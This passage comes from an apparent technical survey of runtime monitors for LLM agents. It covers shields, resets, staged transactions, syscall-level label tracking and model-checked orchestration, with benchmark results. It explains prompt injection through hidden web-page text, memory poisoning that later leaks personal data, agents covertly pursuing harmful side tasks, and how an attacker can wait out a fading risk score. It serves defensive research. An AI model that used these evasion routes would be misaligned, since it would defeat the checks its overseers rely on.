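Waiting is safe only if nothing leaves the company in the meantime. Suppose the assistant schedules a message to a supplier for the evening and then reads the salary file in the afternoon. If the rule counts the message as sent when the mail server sends it, the assistant will violate the rule even if it only waits. A shield would stop the assistant from reading the file while an external message is scheduled. A one-step gate would allow it, and would have no action to block in the evening. The designer can avoid the problem by counting a message as sent when the assistant schedules it.

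The remote-session rules don't meet the condition. With two sessions open, a one-step gate lets the agent open a third, because the rules allow three. If the user then revokes access, the gate can't prevent the missed deadline by blocking actions, because waiting also leads to a violation.

Even an agent with one open session can break the rule by doing nothing after a revocation. A gate can block every action except closing the session, but the session stays open until someone closes it. The shield must therefore be able to close it on the agent's behalf.

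### Events that a monitor can only observe

The user's revocation and the passage of time have something in common: the monitor can't prevent them. Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012), in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, distinguish controllable actions, which a monitor can prevent by terminating the system, from actions that it can only observe. They compare two rules:

- After a failure, nobody may log in for at least three time units.
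- The system must deliver within three time units of every request.

The login rule and the delivery rule are both safety properties, but a monitor that terminates the system can enforce only the login rule. It observes the failure, counts clock ticks and prevents any login that comes too early. The delivery rule still holds when three ticks follow a request, but the fourth tick breaks it. The monitor can't prevent that tick because terminating the system doesn't stop the clock.

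Schneider had already noted that some safety properties are unenforceable. Basin and colleagues give the exact condition. Considering only traces that can actually occur, they prove that a monitor can enforce a rule if and only if

1. every trace that breaks the rule has a bad prefix that ends in a controllable action,
2. an algorithm can decide whether a finite trace is the beginning of a lawful one, and
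3. the empty trace is lawful.

The actions that a monitor can observe but not control are the environment's moves in a shield's game. Only these moves can still happen after the monitor terminates the system, so the first condition means that none of them can turn a lawful trace into a violation. A shield reduces to a gate under the same condition, with waiting in place of stopping.

A designer can test in advance whether a monitor can enforce a given LTL rule. Basin and colleagues show that an algorithm can decide this using memory that grows polynomially with the length of the formula. If the formula contains time limits, the memory may grow exponentially. No algorithm can decide the question in general for rules written as pushdown automata, which are finite-state machines with an added stack.

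Whether a rule can be enforced can depend on what counts as a step. Halting the agent enforces "answer within ten steps" if only the agent's own actions count, but it can't enforce "answer within ten minutes". Xiao and colleagues count the agent's actions as steps and remove blocked actions from the trace. If a rule requires a certain tool call next, the monitor prompts the agent for that call and rejects any other action. The agent can take any amount of time to make the call, and the rule fails only if the session ends before it does.

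A shield can enforce some rules that fail Basin and colleagues' test because it can act in the agent's place, for example by making the delivery itself, and because it can interfere with lawful runs, which their transparency requirement forbids. No transparent monitor can enforce the remote-session rules, because it would have to allow the third session.

### Using a reset before the violation

VRASED can reset after a violation because the reset still keeps the key on the chip. For a physical system, resetting then can be too late. Abate, Feron and Coogan (2019), in *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications*, point out that by the time a monitor detects the danger, the system may no longer be able to obey the rule.

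A reset can still help if the monitor uses it sooner. Let B be the set of positions from which an immediate reset is sure to reach a safe state without a violation, whatever the environment does during the reset. The state after the reset must also belong to B. The monitor allows an action only if it leads to a position in B, and otherwise resets the system.

If the system starts in B, it never breaks the rule, because every action the monitor allows keeps the system in B, and a reset from B is safe. This monitor is a shield whose fallback action is a reset. It may block more actions than necessary, because the agent could have avoided breaking the rule from some positions outside B without a reset.

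In the remote-session example, suppose that a trusted reset closes all sessions when it finishes. The number of sessions that the shield can allow then depends on how long the reset takes:

| Steps the reset takes | Latest start | Sessions the shield can allow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The step after the revocation | 3 |
| 2 | The step of the revocation | 3 |
| 3 or more | None is early enough | 2 |

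With a slow reset, the agent has to close its sessions one by one, so the original limit of two applies again. A monitor that resets the agent only after the machine has reached *Violation* misses the deadline even with the fastest reset.

Abate and colleagues use a more general fallback, a simple backup controller that can keep the system safe if it takes over in a known set of states, which they call the high assurance region. An unverified controller normally runs the system and may leave the region if it has a plan to return. At each step it submits its planned inputs, and the monitor simulates them, allowing for every possible disturbance. If the plan returns the system to the region without a violation, the monitor applies the first input and stores the rest. Otherwise the monitor carries out the rest of the last plan that passed and then hands over to the backup controller. If the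 system starts in the region, it always obeys the rule.

The test used a model car that a person drove by remote control. The car had to be moving faster than 2 metres per second when it passed a mark 2.54 metres from the start. The backup controller brakes to a stop, which is safe only if the car can stop before the mark. One metre from the start, it can do that only at 0.97 metres per second or slower.

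In the trial, the driver first planned to pass the mark fast enough, so the monitor let the car leave the region. The driver then switched to inputs that might have made the car too slow. Braking was no longer guaranteed to be safe, so the monitor completed the stored plan, and the car passed the mark fast enough.

Their formula for the rule is slightly too strong. It uses "until", which also requires the car to pass the mark eventually, so a car that brakes to a permanent stop before the mark violates it. The guarantee holds with "weak until" (W), which allows the car to stay short of the mark forever.

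Restarting the computer is harder to use as a fallback because nothing controls the physical system during the restart. In *Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (2017), Abdi, Chen and colleagues rely on physical inertia, because even an attacker with full control needs time to make a room too hot or crash a helicopter. They developed the argument further in *Guaranteed Physical Security with Restart-Based Design for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018).

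In their design, the computer loads clean software from read-only memory after each restart and keeps its network connections off while it calculates when to restart next. A separate hardware timer accepts this time once and then restarts the computer, whatever the software does. Let δ be the time until the restart begins and T the time it takes. Choosing δ is safe if

- the physical system stays within its limits until δ + T, whatever commands an attacker gives,
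- a trusted safety controller can keep it within its limits for a set period afterward, and
- at the end of that period, the system is in a state from which the safety controller can keep it safe indefinitely.

If no δ meets these conditions, the safety controller stays in charge, with the network still off, until the system is further from danger.

This design doesn't need to detect the attack, since the timer restarts the computer before any attack could cause physical damage. The cost depends on how fast the physical system changes:

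| | Longest safe time before a restart | Share of time the main controller runs |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse heating and cooling | 6,235 seconds | 99.9% |
| Small laboratory helicopter | 1.23 seconds | 64.3% |

The guarantee assumes that the sensors report correctly. It covers only physical damage, so an attacker can still steal data between restarts. Without a calculated δ, regular restarts can be harmful. Abdi and colleagues give an example of a system that is most vulnerable shortly after it starts. Restarting it every 20 seconds makes damage more likely for part of the run, because each restart returns it to that vulnerable period.

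In *Software Fault Tolerance for Cyber-Physical Systems via Full System Restart* (Jagtap, Abdi and colleagues, 2018), a complex controller, such as a neural network, proposes each command. A small verified program accepts the command only if the physical system stays safe both when the computer keeps running and when it restarts with the last command still in effect. Otherwise the program uses the command of a verified base controller, which keeps the system safe but makes no progress toward its goal.

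The longer a restart takes, the fewer states the base controller can handle, and for some systems none are left. Jagtap and colleagues consider faults that stop the verified programs, but not faults that change how they work, so their guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who can rewrite those programs.

### Obligations and the right to stop

In a session that ends, the rule "eventually reply" simply requires a reply before the end. If the agent ends the session with a call named *done*, the rule becomes

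¬done W reply

In words, the agent may not call *done* until it has replied. This is a safety property, and a gate can enforce it by blocking *done* until the agent replies.

*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to agents that follow written company procedures. In its example, an agent has a duty from the start to book a business trip. It must check the distance before booking anything, and it may not book a flight for a trip under 500 kilometres. The system translates the procedure into a game between the agent, which chooses tool calls, and the environment, which chooses their results. It blocks *done* until a booking has succeeded.

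Refusing *done* can't ensure that a booking succeeds, because the airline may reject every attempt or the agent may keep checking the distance. Anand and colleagues therefore limit the number of calls, after which the system accepts *done* even if duties are still open.

They also define safety more loosely than Alshiekh and colleagues do. A call is safe if a complete run that follows the procedure is still possible after it, even if that run depends on favorable results from the environment. Taken literally, this definition would permit the third remote session, because the user might never revoke access. But requiring certainty would be impractical for bookings, because if the airline can always refuse a booking, no action guarantees success and a strict shield would have no winning region.

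The monitor also has to control how the session ends. It can block a call to *done*, but it can only observe a crash, an exhausted budget or a user closing the window. A reset causes a similar problem because the monitor itself ends the run, perhaps with an obligation still open. When the agent finishes, Xiao and colleagues' monitor lists the open obligations and prompts the agent to fulfil them, but it doesn't hold the session open.

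*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) includes a theorem that reflects these limits. Every run that ends in the safe state complies with the specification, but a run can also end in an error state, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that any particular run will end in the safe one. VRASED's soundness result likewise covers only attestations that finish without a reset.

| Mechanism | Guarantee | Main assumptions | If they fail |
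|---|---|---|---|
| Reset on violation, as in VRASED | Every violation that the monitor observes triggers a reset | The signals are accurate, and the reset comes before any harm | The monitor misses the violation or resets too late |
| One-step gate | The agent never breaks the rule | Every action passes through the gate, and waiting is always safe | The rule can break while the gate blocks everything |
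| Shield | The rule holds whatever the modelled environment does | The model includes everything that can happen, and the shield can impose a safe action | The guarantee ends, and some shields then allow everything |
| Reset as a fallback action | The rule holds even during the reset | The reset is trustworthy, and its duration has a known limit | The rule can break before the reset finishes |
| Refusal to stop | The agent can't declare the task finished while a duty is open | The monitor controls how the session ends | The session ends with the duty still open |

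## Can the hardware design be carried over to an agent's tool calls?

VRASED's monitor checks only which code is running, which address it accesses, and whether it reads or writes. An agent's harness has much the same information about a tool call, so a designer can rewrite VRASED's rules for an agent with few changes. VRASED responds to a violation by resetting the chip, which can keep a key from leaving it. This response is harder to carry over because resetting an agent can't recall an email it has already sent.

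### Matching the signals

| VRASED's signal | Counterpart for an agent | Example |
|---|---|---|
| PC | The session or component that makes the call | The personnel department's assistant |
| D_addr | The resource that the call concerns | A salary file |
| R_en and W_en | The kind of call | Reading a file, sending a message |
| DMA_addr and DMA_en | An effect that bypasses the tool interface, and its target | A script that opens a salary file by itself |
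| irq | New text that enters the session during a task | A message from another user |
| reset | Ending the process and discarding the context | Restarting the assistant with an empty conversation |

Suppose that only the personnel department's assistant may read salary files, and only through the company's file tool. In VRASED's form, this policy becomes two rules:

G(¬(session ∈ HR) ∧ read ∧ (resource ∈ SAL) → reset)

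G(bypass ∧ (target ∈ SAL) → reset)

HR is the set of the department's sessions, and SAL is the set of salary files. "Read" is true when a tool call reads a resource, and "bypass" is true when a program accesses a resource that no tool call named. The first rule copies the one that protects VRASED's key, and the second copies the one that forbids DMA access to that key. Both are invariants, so a two-state machine can enforce each, and a model checker could verify the machines as it verified VRASED's.

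If another department's session reads the salary file through the file tool, the output goes to the harness first, and the model receives it only with the next query. A monitor can keep the salaries from the model by ending the process before that query, much as VRASED resets the chip before malware can use what it has loaded. But if a single command reads the file and uploads it, the monitor's reset comes too late to stop the upload.

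The designer also has to decide what a reset does to the monitor's own records. VRASED's machines can start afresh because they only track the current run of the attestation program. But a spending cap's counters have to survive a reset, or an agent could get a new budget by provoking one. The verified monitor in *Agenra* (2026) keeps counters and records of earlier tool calls, but its basic model leaves out resets, so its proofs don't cover this case.

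### Which hardware assumptions have a counterpart

The proof by De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues rests on seven axioms about the processor and the compiler.

| Axiom | Counterpart for an agent | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| A1: PC is accurate | The session identifier shows which session made the call | Yes, if the harness assigns it |
| A2: The address and the read and write signals are accurate | The call's name and arguments show the resource and the operation | For narrow tools, but not for shell commands |
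| A3: The DMA signals are accurate | Every effect outside the tool interface produces an event that the monitor receives | Only if the designer adds a sandbox or a proxy |
| A4: A reset clears all registers, and software can't alter it | Ending the process clears the context, and the agent can't change the restart code | Partly, since files and stored notes remain |
| A5: The interrupt signal is accurate | The harness records all text that enters the context | Yes, because the harness assembles the prompt |
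| A6: No register keeps a function's values after it returns | No tool result stays in the context after the call | No |
| A7: The compiled code matches the verified code | The tools do what their descriptions state | Testing can support this, but nobody has proved it in general |

A1 carries over in a weaker form than the table suggests. On the chip, PC ∈ CR identifies a program in read-only memory that no attacker can change. A session identifier only identifies a conversation, and the model's actions in that conversation depend on all the text in it. If the personnel assistant opens a web page with hidden instructions, any tool calls those instructions prompt will run with that session's rights.

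*ClawMMU* (Hu, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a remedy modelled on the memory management unit, the hardware that checks a program's permissions whenever it accesses memory. The design labels all content with its origin and authority. Before a tool call, it traces each security-relevant argument back to its source. If the agent tries to pay an account whose number came from a fetched invoice, the harness blocks the payment unless the owner approves it.

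This protects the arguments but not the decision to call the tool, since the labels can't capture how text influenced the model. It also requires someone to review every tool and mark which arguments need the check. Hu and colleagues consider a wrong mark the main remaining risk. They have not yet implemented the design.

A6 fails because an agent's tools all return their results to the same context. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that the agents it examined had no deliberate isolation between tools. It suggests giving each tool call its own context, with only the data the call needs and explicit inputs and outputs. That would restore something like A6, though an agent often needs one tool's result to choose the next call.

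A monitor can test A7 while the agent runs. *Soteria* (2026) compares each tool's result with a declared postcondition. For example, if a cancellation tool returns a reservation whose status isn't "cancelled", the system halts because the tool description it relied on was wrong. The tool has already run by then, so the halt only prevents further damage.

### Effects that bypass the tool interface

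VRASED can forbid DMA access to the key because the DMA controller has its own address wires, and the monitor reads them. A tool interface has no such wires, so the designer has to find every other route to a resource and put a check on it.

*Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) describes this problem for laboratories where agents, people and automation scripts control the same instruments. They should all use a common lock before they change an instrument's state. But if the lock is in the tool code, a program that connects directly to EPICS, the instruments' control system, bypasses it. The remedy is to put the lock, along with limits on travel and speed, in the control system or the instrument's firmware, which all the routes share.

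*A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (2026) describes another laboratory's agent, which writes control programs for a trapped-ion experiment but can't send them directly to the server that runs them. A proxy must first authorize each tool call. The proxy can enforce a cap on radio-frequency power, for example, but it doesn't check whether an experiment makes sense.

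*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) includes a theorem about such gates. If the checker is deterministic, isn't a language model and mediates every action, then nothing the model writes can cause an action that the checker denies. The theorem is true, but it follows almost directly from its assumptions. The hardest assumption to meet in practice is that the checker mediates every action.

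### Systems that share parts of the design

Nobody appears to have published a direct port of VRASED's design to language-model agents, in which a small verified monitor would reset the agent as soon as it broke a rule. The case for such a port therefore rests on systems that share parts of the design.

*Quine* (2026) probably comes closest. It runs each agent as an ordinary operating-system process. If the process exceeds its resource limits or attempts an unauthorized operation, the operating system's core, or kernel, terminates it. This works even if the agent is hostile, but it restricts resources and privileges, not the order of tool calls. A kernel is also far too large for the exhaustive check that Anderson demanded.

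*AgentGuardian* (2026) checks the order of tool calls, for example that an agent lists a directory before it reads a file. When it detects a violation, it interrupts the run by raising an alert and notifying the model. In critical cases, such as the deletion of personal files, it may terminate the agent.

*Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (Sharma, 2026) moves the check into protected hardware, where a finite-state machine sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero as the model generates text, so the model can't output a forbidden action. If the machine loses contact with the source of its policies for too long, it halts the agent. A model checker found no violation among 324 states of a simplified version of the design. Sharma has not yet measured the speed on production hardware, and acknowledges that a harmful action in a permitted form would pass the check and leave a record showing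 no violation.

### What a reset can't take back

VRASED's reset is enough because the violation has no lasting effect, but a sent message or a payment has one. An agent's monitor therefore has to check such tool calls before they take effect or hold back their effects until it has checked them.

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes the simplest form of this check. When the agent proposes call t in state s, the monitor suspends it and computes the state that would follow:

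s′ = Δ(s, t)

If the policy rejects s′, the monitor blocks the call and keeps s as the current state, much like Ray's gate. *Soteria* similarly stages each call and runs it only after the policy approves its final arguments.

With this check in place, the two salary rules only need "reset" changed to "block". A reset can still be useful after a block, because it discards any injected instructions that led to the attempt.

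The method assumes that the monitor can compute Δ, which means predicting what the call will do. This is easy for a tool that sends one message to one address. For a shell command that runs an unfamiliar script, the monitor may have no way to find out except to run it, and it then has to do so where the effects can still be discarded.

### Holding back the effects of a whole task

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) borrows the transaction from databases, where a group of changes takes effect only as a whole. In the paper's example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret access key, summarizes them, writes a note about the repair and prepares a Slack message for the on-call team. Each step is normal, but the message may pass on the key.

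Cordon handles such a task in three phases:

1. **Prepare.** File changes go to a shadow copy. The agent's later reads use this copy, so the agent can continue as if the changes had taken effect. Messages and other external actions go to an outbox. Cordon also records which results came from which earlier ones, for example that the summary came from the logs.
2. **Validate.** Cordon checks the task as a whole. Among other things, nothing derived from a secret may go to an unauthorized recipient, and untrusted input may not justify a change to a sensitive file.
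3. **Commit or abort.** If the task passes, Cordon applies the file changes and releases the messages. Otherwise it discards both.

The condition for a commit is

commit(T) → valid(T, C) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D)

T is the transaction, and C combines the user's intent, the agent's authority and the policy. E contains the external effects, W the writes, and D the deletions. All external effects must therefore still be in the outbox when the decision is made.

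Cordon can't roll back a message once it has released it. If a crash interrupts the release, it may be unclear whether the message went out. Cordon then resends the message only if there is evidence that the first attempt failed, and otherwise leaves the case for an audit. This avoids errors such as paying the same invoice twice.

Like an edit automaton, the outbox deadlocks if the agent needs an outside reply, such as a bank's receipt, before it can continue. The designer then has to split the task into smaller transactions, and a check at the end of each one can't account for later steps.

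Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky workflows. In one, a routine-looking helper command added data to a file that controls remote logins. In another, a cleanup command deleted many files in a folder where the agent was allowed to work.

| | Stopped in time | Detected afterward | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0 | 0 | 45 |
| Stand-ins for existing defenses | 14 | 5 | 26 |
| Cordon | 45 | 0 | 0 |

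The workflows were designed around the multi-step risks that Cordon addresses, and the stand-ins imitated types of defense rather than actual products. The result is good evidence that the mechanism works, but not of how far it outperforms those products. Cordon didn't make agents worse at ordinary tasks. Their scores rose from 87.5% to 90.0% on one standard benchmark and stayed at 100% on another.

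The average risky workflow took 25.6 seconds without Cordon and 31.4 seconds with it when the user approved everything, including the wait for approvals. When the user rejected risky steps, the average was 23.6 seconds because many runs ended early.

Another experiment compared ways to undo a failed step on the agent's own machine. Resetting a folder to its last saved version with Git, a version-control tool, left a median of 73 differences because Git ignores untracked files. The agent's task could not continue in any of 15 trials. When the untracked files were also deleted, the task could continue in 12 trials, but changed file permissions were not restored. With Cordon, no differences remained and the task could continue in all 15. So even for local files, a reset restores only the kinds of changes it was designed to cover.

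### Checking what a command actually did

Cordon decides at the end of a task and relies on descriptions of what each tool reads and changes. Tether, by Sistla and colleagues, decides command by command and infers these effects itself. It is meant for agents that run arbitrary shell commands, and it assumes an attacker may control every command and know the whole policy.

Tether runs each command on a disposable file layer, which collects everything the command writes. It translates the command's system calls, such as requests to open a file or connect to a server, into 11 kinds of abstract action, including "read", "copy" and "upload". The changes reach the real files only if the policy allows all of these actions.

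Network requests can't wait for the end of the command, because the command may need the response. A proxy therefore holds each request until the policy has checked everything the command has done so far. If a script sends a permitted request and then makes a forbidden change to a file, Tether can discard the change but can't undo the request.

The policy depends on labels. Every file has one label for confidentiality, from Public through Internal and Sensitive to Secret, and another for whether its content is trustworthy. The agent's context has labels too. When data from several sources mix, the result gets the most restrictive label.

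In the earlier example of the report and the inventory, the labels let Tether tell two identical uploads to GitHub's server apart. The report starts out as Public and the inventory as Sensitive:

| Command | System calls | Inferred action | Label of the report | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Upload the report with curl | openat, read, connect, sendto | upload(report, GitHub) | Public | Allow |
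| 2. Copy the inventory over the report with cp | openat, read, write | copy(inventory, report) | Changes to Sensitive | Allow |
| 3. Repeat the first command | Same as for 1 | upload(report, GitHub) | Sensitive | Deny |

The upload rule depends only on the file's current label, so it doesn't matter how the secret got there. If the agent copies the inventory to a temporary file and from there to the report, each copy keeps the label, and Tether still denies the upload.

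The second command doesn't display the inventory, so the agent's context stays labeled Public and the agent can still upload other files. If the agent instead prints the inventory on the screen, its context becomes Sensitive, and a fuller version of the policy then denies every upload to hosts the user hasn't approved. Tether then behaves like the secret-file machine, but it needs to be this strict only when the secret has reached the model.

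### What Tether proves and what it has to trust

Sistla and colleagues wrote the policy language in the proof system Lean and proved several general properties of it. For example, adding a permissive rule never overrides a denial, and a denied action leaves all labels unchanged. For the 24-rule policy in their experiments, they also proved seven invariants that hold for runs of any length. One is that an agent can't gain administrator rights after it has observed sensitive, secret or untrusted data. A language model helps write these proofs, but Lean checks them, so a mistake by the model can't make a false theorem pass.

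These theorems are about sequences of abstract actions, just as VRASED's proof is about signals. They hold for the real machine only if Tether infers the right actions from the system calls. This assumption takes the place of axioms A1 to A3. The trusted components therefore include this inference step, the driver for the disposable file layer, and Lean's proof checker and runtime, in addition to the kernel, tracer, proxy and compiler.

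Sistla and colleagues tested the inference step because they couldn't prove it correct. A program generated chains of file operations with known results, carried them out in randomly chosen ways, and compared Tether's labels and decisions with the correct ones. They also had a language model attack Tether on ten tasks. The model succeeded in 40% of its attempts against an early version and in none against the third version. One of the gaps they fixed involved hard links, which give one file several names.

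### How well Tether detects attacks

The main evaluation replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks for coding agents. In the adversarial runs, an agent worked on a normal task while secretly pursuing a harmful one. The baseline was Auto Mode, a feature of Anthropic's Claude Code in which a language model judges each command. Auto Mode ran once with its default rules and once with Tether's policy added to its instructions.

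| Benchmark | Monitor | Attacks blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Tether | 199 of 199 (100%) | 5 of 218 (2.3%) |
| | Auto Mode | 173 of 199 (86.9%) | 77 of 218 (35.3%) |
| | Auto Mode with the policy | 164 of 199 (82.4%) | 32 of 218 (14.7%) |
| LinuxArena | Tether | 145 of 145 (100%) | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |
| | Auto Mode | 142 of 145 (97.9%) | 78 of 1,372 (5.7%) |
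| | Auto Mode with the policy | 143 of 145 (98.6%) | 23 of 1,372 (1.7%) |

Tether clearly does better on the first benchmark. On LinuxArena, Auto Mode with the policy missed only two attacks and blocked a third as many harmless runs as Tether. But Auto Mode can give different verdicts on the same run, and it didn't detect attacks hidden inside scripts.

Of Tether's 74 false alarms, 50 were unrequested edits to protected files, and 7 were requests to hosts not declared in the task. The other 17 came from commands such as a search through all files, which opens secret files along with the rest. The system calls don't show whether the agent used the contents of the secret files, so Tether treats the contents as used.

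The 100% applies only to runs in which Tether could trace and interpret every action. Sistla and colleagues also examined the other runs that they could replay. Of these, 28.2% on MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% on LinuxArena needed a judgment about content, for example because the agent put malicious code into a file it was allowed to edit. No rule about data flows can detect that. Another 36.3% and 71.5%, respectively, involved background processes or databases. Tether can intercept these only with a stricter policy that prohibits all such operations, including harmless ones.

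The policy was refined on runs from the benchmarks, so it might do worse on unfamiliar tasks. The attacks were also recorded in advance, so the agents couldn't adapt to Tether. Only the much smaller ten-task test covered adaptive attacks.

Even a low rate of false alarms matters when attacks are rare. If 10 of 10,000 runs were attacks and Tether performed as it did on the two benchmarks combined, it would block all 10 along with about 465 harmless runs. A user who reviews blocked actions by hand would soon get into the habit of allowing them.

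### Model-checking the agent's orchestration

*AgentVerify* (2026) applies model checking to the agent itself. It describes the agent's orchestration, the program that connects the model with its tools, memory and users, as a finite-state machine with about 120 states. It treats the language model as an oracle that may make any choice the machine allows. VRASED's verification likewise assumes nothing about what the malware will do.

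If the machine included everything the orchestration permits, a model checker could show before deployment that no choice by the model leads to a violation. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026), which covers detecting conflicts between agents in recorded runs, describes AgentVerify's approach as better suited to checking safety rules across complex arrangements of agents.

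However, the experiments in *AgentVerify* tested a weaker method, which builds its model from a single recorded run and checks whether that run obeyed the rules. These rules include 23 LTL templates, such as "no email after a deletion". The check proves nothing about other runs, and it detects violations only after they have happened.

The test used 15 synthetic scenarios, each with a harmless counterpart. The score is the average of precision (the share of alarms that were right) and recall (the share of violations detected):

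| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| AgentVerify's analysis after the run | 86.67% |
| Separate conditions for each action | 80.00% |
| Handwritten rules at runtime | 46.67% |
| A trained text classifier | 13.33% |
| AgentVerify's own runtime monitor | 6.67% |

The difference between the first two methods wasn't statistically significant. The runtime monitor did worst and missed all six violations that the human annotators classed as catastrophic. It requires each obligation to be met within a fixed number of steps, and the violations in the harder scenarios were spread over more steps than that.

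This flaw is specific to that monitor, and other runtime monitors can avoid it. "No email after a deletion" is a safety property, and a gate needs only one bit of memory to enforce it, however many steps separate the two actions.

AgentVerify's other weakness is harder to fix. A person has to assign each event to a state, which works only if the event shows what the agent did. An event like "run this script" does not show this, unlike a call to a database tool.

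## Can a monitor protect what an agent writes to memory?

A memory write may do no harm until a later session reads it. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) describes an attack in which an agent reads text from an outsider, such as an email, and silently saves part of it to memory. The entry persists across sessions until someone deletes it. When the user later discusses a sensitive topic, such as health or finances, the entry leads the agent to send personal information to the attacker.

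A reset that clears only the context doesn't stop this attack. Checking text when the agent saves it is difficult, because a harmful entry can look just like a valid fact, policy or past experience (*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, 2026). *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) tested a safety reminder placed before and after the user's prompt. The reminder reduced harmful writes, but once the memory contained a malicious instruction, attacks in later sessions succeeded almost as often as they did without the reminder.

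An agent can also write to memory without calling a memory tool. When the harness compacts a long conversation, the summary may carry over an outsider's text without showing where it came from. *Compaction Laundering* (2026), which studies this problem in coding agents, and OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, both recommend attaching a record of origin to every memory write.

### What a reset may clear

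A reset can affect the agent's context, the agent's stored memory and the monitor's own record. The context is the text the model receives with its next query. The stored memory is the notes and files that a later session can read. The monitor's record contains the state of its finite-state machine, its counters and its labels.

Suppose the office assistant reads the salary file, which moves the secret-file machine from *clean* to *exposed*, and then saves a note with the salaries. A reset clears the context and returns the machine to *clean*, but keeps the note. In the next session, the assistant reads the note. The note isn't on the list of secret files, so the machine stays in *clean* and the gate lets the assistant email the salaries to a supplier.

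Under the original formula, G(read_secret → G ¬send_external), a reset is just another event in the trace, so the machine could never return to *clean* and the assistant could never write to a supplier again. The designer probably wants a weaker rule that forbids external messages only while the context might still contain the secret.

After a reset the context is empty, so the secret can return only if the assistant reads a copy. Reading a copy labelled "secret" moves the machine back to *exposed* before the next message, but the assistant can read an unlabelled copy in *clean* and send it out. The monitor may therefore drop the "exposed" mark only if every copy the agent can still reach is labelled. The salary file meets this condition because it stays on the list.

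| The assistant's notes | The "exposed" mark | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kept without labels | Dropped | The secret can leave the company |
| Kept without labels | Kept | Safe, but the assistant can never send an external message again |
| Kept with labels | Dropped | Safe, and the assistant can write to suppliers until it rereads a labelled note |
| Erased | Dropped | Safe, but the assistant loses its notes |

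A monitor can't recognise every copy of the secret, since a note may paraphrase or encode it. It should therefore label everything the assistant writes in the *exposed* state, much as Sistla and colleagues' system passes the context's label to each file the agent writes. A message scheduled for later or a script still running may also contain the secret, so the reset has to cancel both.

De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues similarly require VRASED to prevent ordinary software from accessing any traces of the key that remain after a reset.

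Finding every copy of a planted memory can be hard. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for planted memories, separately counts sessions that retrieve the original planted entry and sessions that retrieve copies from elsewhere in memory. Deleting the original would not protect a session that retrieves a copy. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) points out that removal becomes even harder once an agent has passed its memories to other agents.

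The condition also applies to planted instructions, with the label "untrusted" instead of "secret". A reset removes such an instruction from the context, but the next session can be trusted only if every note derived from the instruction is gone or labelled.

### Monitors that start afresh with every task

*Safety Does Not Compose* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) argues that many safeguards discard their own record while the agent keeps its memory. The paper considers agents that work in a loop. A person sets one goal, and the agent then repeatedly finds tasks, carries them out, stores what it learned and decides whether to continue.

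A safeguard has *per-trajectory reset* if its safety state returns to the same fixed value at the start of every trajectory. A trajectory is the agent's run on a single task. The safety state might include a count of recent violations or the agent's current privileges. Unlike VRASED's reset, which clears the monitored system, this one resets the safeguard's own state.

A monitor that resets for each trajectory can't enforce rules that span several tasks, such as a daily spending cap, because its counters restart at zero with each task.

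The central theorem of Wu and colleagues concerns what a monitor can observe. Let Vᵢ be everything it observes in iteration i of the loop, including any memory the agent recalls. The monitor raises an alarm based on Vᵢ alone. Suppose that the whole sequence V₁, …, V_N has the same probability distribution under attack as in normal use. Then

P(alarm in some iteration | attack) = P(alarm in some iteration | normal use)

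The monitor's alarm depends only on its observations, and these attacks produce the same distribution of observations as normal loops, so the alarm is equally likely in both. A monitor that detects 99% of these attacks will also raise an alarm in 99% of normal loops, however capable it is.

The theorem assumes identical observations, which Wu and colleagues state is not a consequence of per-trajectory reset, so it doesn't show that the reset causes the problem. A monitor that stored all its past observations would do no better, because the stored sequences also have the same distribution. It needs different evidence, such as a record of when someone issued an authorization. Wu and colleagues also don't claim that their own test attacks meet the assumption. In one of them, harmless-looking fragments accumulate in memory over several iterations, but the monitor may observe the recalled fragments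 together at the end.

### Repeated attempts and fading suspicion

Even a small failure rate can add up over a long loop. Suppose that a safeguard fails with probability 5% in each iteration and that its failures are independent. The probability of at least one failure in 14 iterations is

1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.51

Independence is a strong assumption because a deterministic filter that blocks an attack once will block the same attack every time. Even without independence, 0.51 is a lower bound if each iteration has at least a 5% chance of failure, whatever happened in the earlier ones.

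The experimental results of Wu and colleagues don't fit a constant failure rate. Against ordinary safeguards that reset with each trajectory, one set of attacks had succeeded in 2.9% of loops after 5 iterations, 6.2% after 10, and still 6.2% after 20. If the rate from the first 5 iterations had held, the attacks would have succeeded in about 11% of loops after 20.

An obvious repair is to carry a risk score from one iteration to the next and let it fade:

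Ξᵢ = max(rᵢ, γ·Ξᵢ₋₁)

Here rᵢ is the risk observed in iteration i, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. The monitor blocks a sensitive action while Ξ is at least θ. If the monitor observes a risk of ρ and nothing suspicious afterward, the number of iterations until it allows the action again is

k = ⌊log(ρ/θ) / log(1/γ)⌋ + 1

The brackets mean rounding down. For ρ = 0.8, γ = 0.7 and θ = 0.5, the score falls from 0.8 to 0.56 and then to 0.392, so the monitor allows the action after two iterations. An attacker only has to wait that long, however long the loop runs. The condition for dropping the "exposed" mark doesn't justify fading either, because an unlabelled copy doesn't disappear with time.

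Wu and colleagues propose LoopHarness, a set of checks around the agent's existing safeguards. Once one of its own rules is broken, for example when a rejected task is resubmitted without a new authorization, LoopHarness sets γ to 1 for the rest of the loop, so the score can no longer fall. A high score alone doesn't trigger this change, so an attacker who breaks none of these rules can still wait for the score to fade.

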